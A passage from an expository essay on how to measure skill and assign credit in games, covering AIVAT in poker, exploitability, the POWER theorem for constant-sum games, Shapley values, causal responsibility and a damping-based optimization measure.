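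AIVAT uses the programmers' knowledge of their own program's strategy. Good poker requires random choices, so whether a program bluffs on a given hand is also a matter of luck. If the strategy bluffs one time in three, AIVAT corrects for that choice as it would for a card. It also averages over all the private cards the program might have held. The opponent couldn't see these cards, so they would have acted the same way whichever ones the program held. AIVAT gives more weight to the cards with which the program would have been more likely to bet as it did.

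Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. In a separate test on a million hands, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found that AIVAT lowered the standard deviation by 68%, which also cuts the number of hands needed to about a tenth.

AIVAT was important for evaluating Pluribus, a program that played six-player poker against professionals. In the experiment with five humans and one copy of Pluribus, the program lost money overall, but the AIVAT analysis showed it to be superhuman. Kim and Sandholm (2026) show how such an analysis could go wrong in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They chose the value estimates for 10,000 hands from the experiment after seeing the results.

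When they chose estimates that made the corrected results as uniform as possible, all 14 players seemed to win more than two big blinds per hand, 20 times a rate that poker players already consider immense. This is impossible, since the players can only win money from each other. They then chose estimates that "proved" Pluribus was a winner, and others that "proved" it was a loser, each with a p-value below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰.

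The guarantee that any value estimates give the right average applies only to estimates chosen without looking at the results, so this doesn't contradict it. Kim and Sandholm recommend fixing the estimates before the evaluation, and stress that the original findings about Pluribus were correct. They also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates can reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43%, at the risk of some bias.

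Even a flawless AIVAT analysis gives only a player's average winnings against the opponents they actually faced. It removes luck from the identity but leaves both sides' errors in it.

### Exploitability

In poker and matching pennies, it often makes no sense to call a single choice an error. Showing heads isn't a mistake, but showing heads 80% of the time is, because Bob can take advantage of it. We therefore need a measure for whole strategies. The exploitability of A's strategy is

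value of the game − A's expected payoff against a best-responding opponent.

In matching pennies, if Alice shows heads 60% of the time, Bob's best response is always to show tails. She then wins 40% of games instead of 50%, so her exploitability is 0.1. If she shows heads 80% of the time, her exploitability is 0.3. The duality gap we used for learning players is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

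The definition of exploitability mentions an opponent but doesn't depend on who Alice actually plays, because the rules of the game determine how much a best response can win against her strategy. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, and in a two-player zero-sum game it secures at least the value of the game against any opponent. MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that games with more than two players have no such guarantee.

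In a game with three players, a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium can still lose every time. In one coin game, each player shows heads or tails. If one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays 1 to each of the others, and if all three match, nobody pays. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails. A player who has learned to show heads by playing against copies of itself will lose 2 every time against two opponents who have learned to show tails, because its strategy belongs to a different equilibrium from theirs.

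A player can perform well on average and still be highly exploitable. In Go, nobody can compute a best response to KataGo, but any opponent that beats it sets a lower bound on its exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is one half by symmetry. KataGo, at a level of search where it plays much better than any human, won less than 3% of its games against the adversary, so its exploitability at that level is at least 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.5. An amateur can't be much more exploitable than that, so exploitability hardly distinguishes KataGo from players it easily beats.

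### POWER in constant-sum games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, which Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner published in 2021, defines a player's POWER as the highest expected reward the player could get while the others keep their strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. If the goal is fixed, POWER is the payoff from a best response.

Their theorem concerns games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same constant. The players' POWER then adds up to at least that constant, and equals it exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player's best available reward is at least as high as the reward that player expects. The expected rewards add up to the constant, so the best available rewards add up to at least the constant. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by changing strategy, which is the definition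 of an equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so that the constant is zero. If both players always play rock, every game is a tie, but either player could win every game by switching to paper. So each has a POWER of 1, and the total is 2.

| A's strategy | B's strategy | A's payoff | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always rock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
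| Always paper | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Always rock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Random" means choosing each option a third of the time. In this game, the total POWER also equals the sum of the players' exploitabilities. Stavrianos describes the excess over the constant as double counting. When one player makes a mistake, that player could correct it and the opponents could exploit it, so the same lost reward counts toward the POWER of both.

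In the first three rows, A's POWER stays at 1 whatever A does, because it depends only on B's strategy. Stavrianos acknowledged this in the comments, writing that better play doesn't change a player's own POWER but lowers the opponents' POWER. POWER therefore measures the opportunities that others leave open, so someone who plays very badly can still have a lot of it.

One commenter, adamShimi, thought the theorem formalised something obvious, since playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected the total to be constant in every case and at first hadn't believed the theorem. adamShimi became somewhat more interested after rereading the proof and realising that he had taken POWER to mean whether a player will win, rather than how well the player could do if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed.

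Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the finding that collective POWER increases as everyone plays worse, since nobody is better off as a result. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of a fixed total. Turner thought it would be misleading to treat a varying quantity as constant, and defended the result as a case where ordinary intuitions about power are wrong.

The proof is short, and for two players with fixed goals, the excess is the duality gap, which game theorists already used. The theorem extends this to any number of players and a range of possible goals. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games as one extreme of a wider relationship between how scarce POWER is and how far players' goals agree. At the other extreme are games in which everyone has the same payoff.

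### Credit for perfect play

If A correctly takes one stone first in the four-stone game, B loses whatever B does. Neither player makes an error, so under the identity, A's win is due entirely to the starting position. Similarly, two perfect checkers players draw, and neither gets any credit.

Even if we read the identity as a measure of how far players fall short of the best possible play, a player with no shortfall has not necessarily shown any skill. B made no errors in the four-stone game because B had no opportunity to make one. To credit A for the correct opening move, we have to compare A with a player who might have got it wrong. A player who chose at random would take two stones half the time and lose a won game, so A's move was worth half a game more than a random one. This is a reasonable answer, but it brings back the random baseline from Yudkowsky's measure, which still has to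 be justified.

The number of errors also depends on the opponent, even though the standard for judging them does not. A strong opponent can create difficult positions in which anyone would make more mistakes. Zare gives the example of the "blitz", an all-out attack in backgammon that is hard to carry out correctly but easy to defend against correctly. He advises players to avoid positions they find hard if avoiding them loses less than the errors they would expect to make there.

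Playing to an opponent's weaknesses can look like a mistake too. Suppose that A, in a drawn chess position, can either force a draw or set a trap that wins if B falls for it and loses if B finds the right reply. If nine in ten club players fall for it, A averages 0.9 points by setting the trap, instead of 0.5. Yet in the identity, the trap counts as a half-point error by A every time, and the 0.9 points come from B's errors. Setting the trap would therefore lower a rating based on the quality of A's moves, even though it nearly doubles A's average score. Counting the trap as an error is fair if we want to know how A would do against a perfect opponent, but not if we want to know how well A can beat club players.

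In poker, it can be hard even to tell whether a move was a mistake. Bob didn't raise immediately when the two sixes appeared, and Zinkevich and colleagues estimate that this cost him a sizable fraction of a bet. They add that he may have been setting a trap to win more later, when the bets doubled.

Rock-paper-scissors is the hardest case for perfect play as a standard of power. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, and so plays perfectly by that measure. But this player averages zero against everyone, including someone who always plays rock, and is identical to the random player used as the baseline for zero optimization.

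This coincidence disappears if the game also lets players forfeit. The perfect player still chooses among rock, paper and scissors, but a player who picks at random from all four options forfeits a quarter of the time, so the perfect player wins 0.25 per game on average. In chess or Go, where there are far more ways to go wrong, perfect play would beat a random player almost every time.

But adding a bad option lets the perfect player gain only against opponents who choose it. Someone who always plays rock still breaks even on average against the perfect player, just as Bob does against Alice's fair coin in matching pennies, whatever his habits.

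## Dividing the credit for one result between two players

Counting errors shows how far each player fell short of perfect play, but not what each added to the result. The natural way to measure a player's contribution is to replace that player with an idle one and see how much the result changes.

Credits in this section are changes in A's chance of winning, so a player who makes things harder for A gets a negative credit. In the token game with strengths 3 and 2, A wins 88.4% of the time. If A idled, A would win 3.0% of the time, so A's credit is +85 percentage points. If B idled, A would win 99.6% of the time, so B's credit is −11. The two credits add up to +74, but A would win half the games if both players idled, so their play together raised A's chance by only 38 points.

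Partners run into the same difficulty. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a group that earns 1 if every member takes part and nothing otherwise. The group loses the full 1 if any member leaves, so each member's contribution is 1, but the group has only 1 to divide among them.

Replacement credit measures each player's effect when the other is already playing. Suppose instead that the players join one at a time, each replacing an idle player.

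| A's chance of winning | Both idle | After the first joins | After both join |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 50% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| B joins first | 50% | 3.0% | 88.4% |

The changes add up to 38 points in either order. But A contributes +50 if it joins first and +85 if it joins second, while B contributes −47 if it joins first and −11 if it joins second.

### The Shapley value

If we have no reason to prefer one order, we can average over both. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for groups of any size. As Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts it, the players line up in a random order, and each one's value is the average difference they make on joining those ahead of them. Write v(S) for A's chance of winning when the players in S play and the others idle. For two players, the value of A is

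½ · [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ · [v(A and B) − v(B)].

This gives A about +67 points, the average of 49.6 and 85.3. B gets about −29, the average of −47.0 and −11.2. The two credits add up to the actual change of 38.

Shapley defined v(S) as the amount that the members of S can be sure of winning whatever the others do. In a two-player game with a constant total, this definition credits each player with the value of the game to that player, however well or badly the two actually play. In matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob can each secure half a win per game on average, and together they always have exactly one win. Alice therefore adds one half whether she joins first or second. To credit actual play, we need the version with idle players.

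Shapley also assumed that players measure utility on one scale and can transfer it freely, as if it were money. Opponents have no common scale, for the reasons Demski gave, but we don't need one here because we are dividing a single quantity, A's chance of winning.

### Which axioms suit opponents

Averaging over orders is the only way of dividing the credit that meets a few simple requirements. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, starts from the following four and shows that another condition can replace the last.

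1. Efficiency: the credits add up to the total change.
2. Symmetry: two players who always make the same difference get the same credit.
3. Null player: a player who never makes any difference gets no credit.
4. Additivity: the credit for two games taken together is the sum of the credits for each.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* has only three axioms, because its efficiency axiom already requires any group whose members alone determine the result to share all the credit.

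Efficiency makes obvious sense for partners dividing money they have earned, since they can't pay out more than the total. Opponents have no such sum to divide. If both players of the token game have strength 3, A's chance stays at 50%, and their credits of +50 and −50 cancel. Efficiency is still useful for bookkeeping, but we can't read the credits as shares, since A's +67 would be 176% of the total.

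Symmetry is harder to apply to opponents. Suppose a player's credit depends only on the differences that player makes, which for A are +50 and +85. If A played alongside an exact copy, each would add 50 points alone and 85 on joining the other. Together they would add 135, and by symmetry and efficiency each would get half, or 67.5. A makes the same two differences in the real game, so A must get 67.5 there too. But this argument relies on an impossible game, because a chance of winning can't rise by 135 points. The copy is also A's partner, while the other player in the real game is A's opponent.

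For opponents, a better requirement is that swapping their strengths also swaps their credits, with the signs reversed. This too leads to the plain average, as long as the weights for the two orders don't change from game to game. Suppose we gave a weight of 70% to the order in which A joins first. An A of strength 3 facing a B of strength 2 would get +60, but after the swap, the B of strength 3 would get −75 instead of the required −60.

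The null player axiom seems harmless, since it only means that an idle player gets no credit. Additivity suits contests well if we measure results in points, because a match score is the sum of its game scores.

### Log-odds and order

In the token game, A's strength improves A's odds by the same factor against every opponent, as we saw with Elo ratings, so the order in which we credit the players makes no difference on the log-odds scale.

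| | Change in A's chance of winning | Change in A's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | +49.6 points | +7.9 bits |
| A joins second | +85.3 points | +7.9 bits |
| B joins first | −47.0 points | −5.0 bits |
| B joins second | −11.2 points | −5.0 bits |

Each player contributes the same number of bits whether it joins first or second, so its Shapley value, which averages the two contributions, is that same number. Percentage points hide this because a chance can't exceed 100%. A's 7.9 bits can add at most 50 points when A joins first, but up to 97 when B has already pushed the chance down to 3%.

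The order in which we credit the players doesn't matter exactly when their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects on the scale we use. The token game and opposed outcome pumps both meet this condition in log-odds.

The log-odds scale has its own drawbacks. The expected wins in two games add up to the expected wins in both, but the log-odds don't add this way, so additivity loses its natural meaning. The log-odds are also infinite if a player is certain to win. In the game with four stones, a perfect A who moves first always wins, whether B is idle or perfect. B's effect would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, as with the two perfect outcome pumps.

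### Credit in a circle

Even in log-odds, the order in which players join matters again when they beat one another in a circle. Among the three players, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If C is the replacement for both seats, A's side wins half the games before A or B joins. If A joins first, that side's chance of winning falls to 30%, because C beats A, and then rises to 70% when B joins. If B joins first, the chance also falls to 30%, because B beats C, and then rises to 70% when A joins.

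So each player contributes −20 points by joining first and +40 by joining second, which gives each a Shapley value of +10. B gets as much credit for A's wins as A does. This makes some sense, because A does much better against B than against C, but it doesn't measure how hard B was trying to beat A.

In bits, A contributes −1.2 by joining first and +2.4 by joining second. The difference, 3.7 bits, is the sum of the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back. A's contribution on joining second is A's log-odds against B minus the log-odds of the replacement, C, against B. Subtracting A's contribution on joining first, which is A's log-odds against C, gives the sum around the loop. The split of credit in log-odds is therefore independent of order for every pair and every choice of replacement if and only if all such loops sum to zero, which is also the condition for Elo ratings to reproduce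 the results exactly.

### Responsibility for a finished game

So far we have divided up a chance of winning, but after a game, people want to know who was responsible for the result that occurred. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility, building on a definition of cause by Halpern and Judea Pearl. An action is fully responsible for a result if the result would not have happened without it. Otherwise, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the action to become decisive. An action that isn't a cause gets zero.

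If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide it, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is decisive, so the six voters who cast them have degree 1 and the other five have degree 0. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, so this is not a division of credit in Shapley's sense.

We can apply the definition to the token game by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each move. The token moves toward A's end if the number is below a/(a+b), which is 0.6 when both play and one third when A idles. We then replay each game that A won, using the same numbers but with A idle. An idle A would have won 3.0% of all games, and A also wins those when it plays, because any number that moves the token toward A's end when A idles also does so when A plays. In another 85.3% of games, A wins only because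 it plays, so it is fully responsible for the win. B has degree 0 for every win by A, because an idle B would have lost those games as well.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent knew before acting. In their example of a ten-person firing squad, only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, so each marksman's degree of blame is one tenth. Before a token game, when nobody knows the random numbers, A's expected degree of responsibility for winning is 0.853. This equals A's replacement credit, the figure for joining second, because the causal definition changes one player's action and leaves the other's in place.

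In matching pennies, by contrast, both players have degree 1. If both coins show heads, Alice wins, but she would have lost if either player alone had shown tails. Bob therefore has degree 1 even though he was trying to avoid a match. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, discuss the case in which the coins differ. They point out that each player caused the result, in that a different choice would have prevented it, but neither could knowingly have prevented it, because neither knew what the other would show. The paper then uses the Shapley value to turn the responsibility of groups into shares for individuals. Since either player alone could have changed the result, each gets half.

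This treats the loser as having helped to cause the win. That can happen in matching pennies because neither heads nor tails works against Alice in itself, and the causal definitions ignore what Bob wanted. In the token game, B's strength always works against A, so B never helps to cause A's win.

### Damping a disturbance

On its wiki page *Optimization*, Dovetail, a group working on the theory of agents, uses "optimizer" for the region of a system to which we can attribute the system's optimization. In 2022, J Bostock proposed a way to measure how hard one part of a causal network is optimizing another. The measure requires neither preferences nor a baseline distribution.

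Start with what actually happened, and choose a part A of the network. Nudge one variable outside A, let everything respond, and record the change x in some later variable. Then repeat the nudge while making A behave exactly as it originally did, as if nothing had happened, and record the change y. A's optimization is

−log |x/y|,

in the limit of a very small nudge. It is positive if A's response damps the disturbance and negative if it amplifies it. In Bostock's simulation of a thermostat, making the thermostat twice as strong doubled the measure, and a large swing in temperature from outside made no difference.

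In the token game, both players score zero on this measure, even though both affect how often A wins, which is 88.4% of games. Neither player changes strength when someone moves the token, so holding a player to its original behaviour changes nothing, and x equals y.

Players who do respond get positive scores, even when they oppose each other. Suppose two heating systems control one room. Each minute, A closes 30% of the gap between the current temperature and 30 degrees, and B closes 20% of the gap to 20 degrees. The room settles at 26. If someone nudges the temperature, half of the nudge remains after a minute when both systems respond, 80% when only B does, and 70% when only A does. After ten minutes, A scores 6.8 bits and B scores 4.9. If A aimed for 40 degrees instead, the room would settle at 32 and the scores would be the same. The scores measure how firmly each system holds the room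 steady, but not which system brings the room closer to its target.

The order in which the systems start responding matters here too. If neither system responded, the nudge would persist, so the two together damp it by 10 bits, less than the sum of their scores. If A starts first, it contributes only 5.1 bits. Averaging over both orders gives A 6.0 bits and B 4.0 bits. If the systems acted continuously instead of once a minute, their rates of damping would add, and the order would no longer matter.

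Bostock also tried the measure on the Lorenz equations, a model with three interacting variables. One variable had a negative score even with settings that make all three settle to zero, so one part of a system can amplify disturbances while the system as a whole settles.

### A loser who made the winner play well

In the earlier game with four stones, the players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Here, an idle player chooses at random among the legal moves.

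| Who plays perfectly | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Neither | 62.5% |
| A only | 100% |
| B only | 25% |
| Both | 100% |

A perfect B always loses to a perfect A, just as an idle B does, so B's replacement credit is zero. Yet B's skill is the reason A had to play well. It raises A's credit, the points lost if an idle player replaced A, from 37.5 against an idle B to 75 against a perfect one. The election example has the same feature, because votes for the loser have degree 0 but raise the degree of each winning vote from 1/6 to 1.

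The Shapley value gives B about −19 points and A +56. B's share comes entirely from the order in which B joins first, and it reflects what B would have done to an A who played at random. Whether that belongs in the credit for this result is debatable. I would count it as evidence about B rather than as an effect B had, since the real A left B no opportunity.

### A win that was coming anyway

Suppose A traps B's queen and B resigns. A didn't know that B had stopped watching the clock and would have lost on time two moves later. Any replacement for A who could survive two more moves would also have won, so A's replacement credit is zero.

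In a simpler case that philosophers discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, but most people would still say that she broke it. Chockler and Halpern agree, and give Billy's throw a degree of responsibility of 0. Suzy's degree depends on which hypothetical cases we allow. If we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, her throw is decisive and has degree 1. If we can't, because Billy doesn't miss, we have to make one change and imagine that he never threw, so her degree is ½.

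Baier and colleagues object that a rock missing its target is not something any player chose. They compare players' strategies only with other strategies, and hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They point out that if two assassins shot someone at the same moment, we would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first.

In the chess game, A's trap gets a credit of 0, ½ or 1, depending on the rule. Zero is right if we want to know what difference A made to the result. It would be a poor guide to A's ability, because the trap was just as good whether or not B was watching the clock.

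### A strong replacement

A chess team that loses its top player will send in another good player, so an idle replacement is convenient but not always realistic. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal or typical, since this affects what people call a cause. The next table shows how the credits in the token game change when the same replacement, of a given strength, stands in for either player.

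| Replacement's strength | Shapley value in points: A, B | Log-odds in bits: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (idle) | +67, −29 | +7.9, −5.0 |
| 2 | +38, 0 | +2.9, 0 |
| 3 | 0, +38 | 0, +2.9 |
| 4 | −20, +58 | −2.1, +5.0 |

The totals stay the same, but we can get almost any split by changing the replacement. With a replacement of strength 3, A gets no credit and the whole result is due to B's weakness. At least in bits, a stronger replacement lowers A's figure and raises B's by the same amount, so the difference between two candidates for A's seat doesn't depend on the replacement.

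One might try to avoid the choice by including the substitute as a third player. Shapley's paper has an example of this kind, a market in which a left and a right glove are worth $1 as a pair and nothing apart. If one player owns a left glove and two others each own a right one, removing either owner of a right glove doesn't reduce the total value, so their replacement credits are zero. Their Shapley values are one sixth of a dollar each, and the owner of the left glove gets two thirds.

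If A's team also has a substitute of strength 3, and only one of them can play, A's credit falls from +67 to +31 and B's shrinks from −29 to −23, averaged over the six orders in which A, the substitute and B could join. The substitute also gets +31. That may be a fair way to divide a team's wages, since either player could have filled the place. But as an account of who won the game, it gives nearly half of A's original credit to someone who didn't play.
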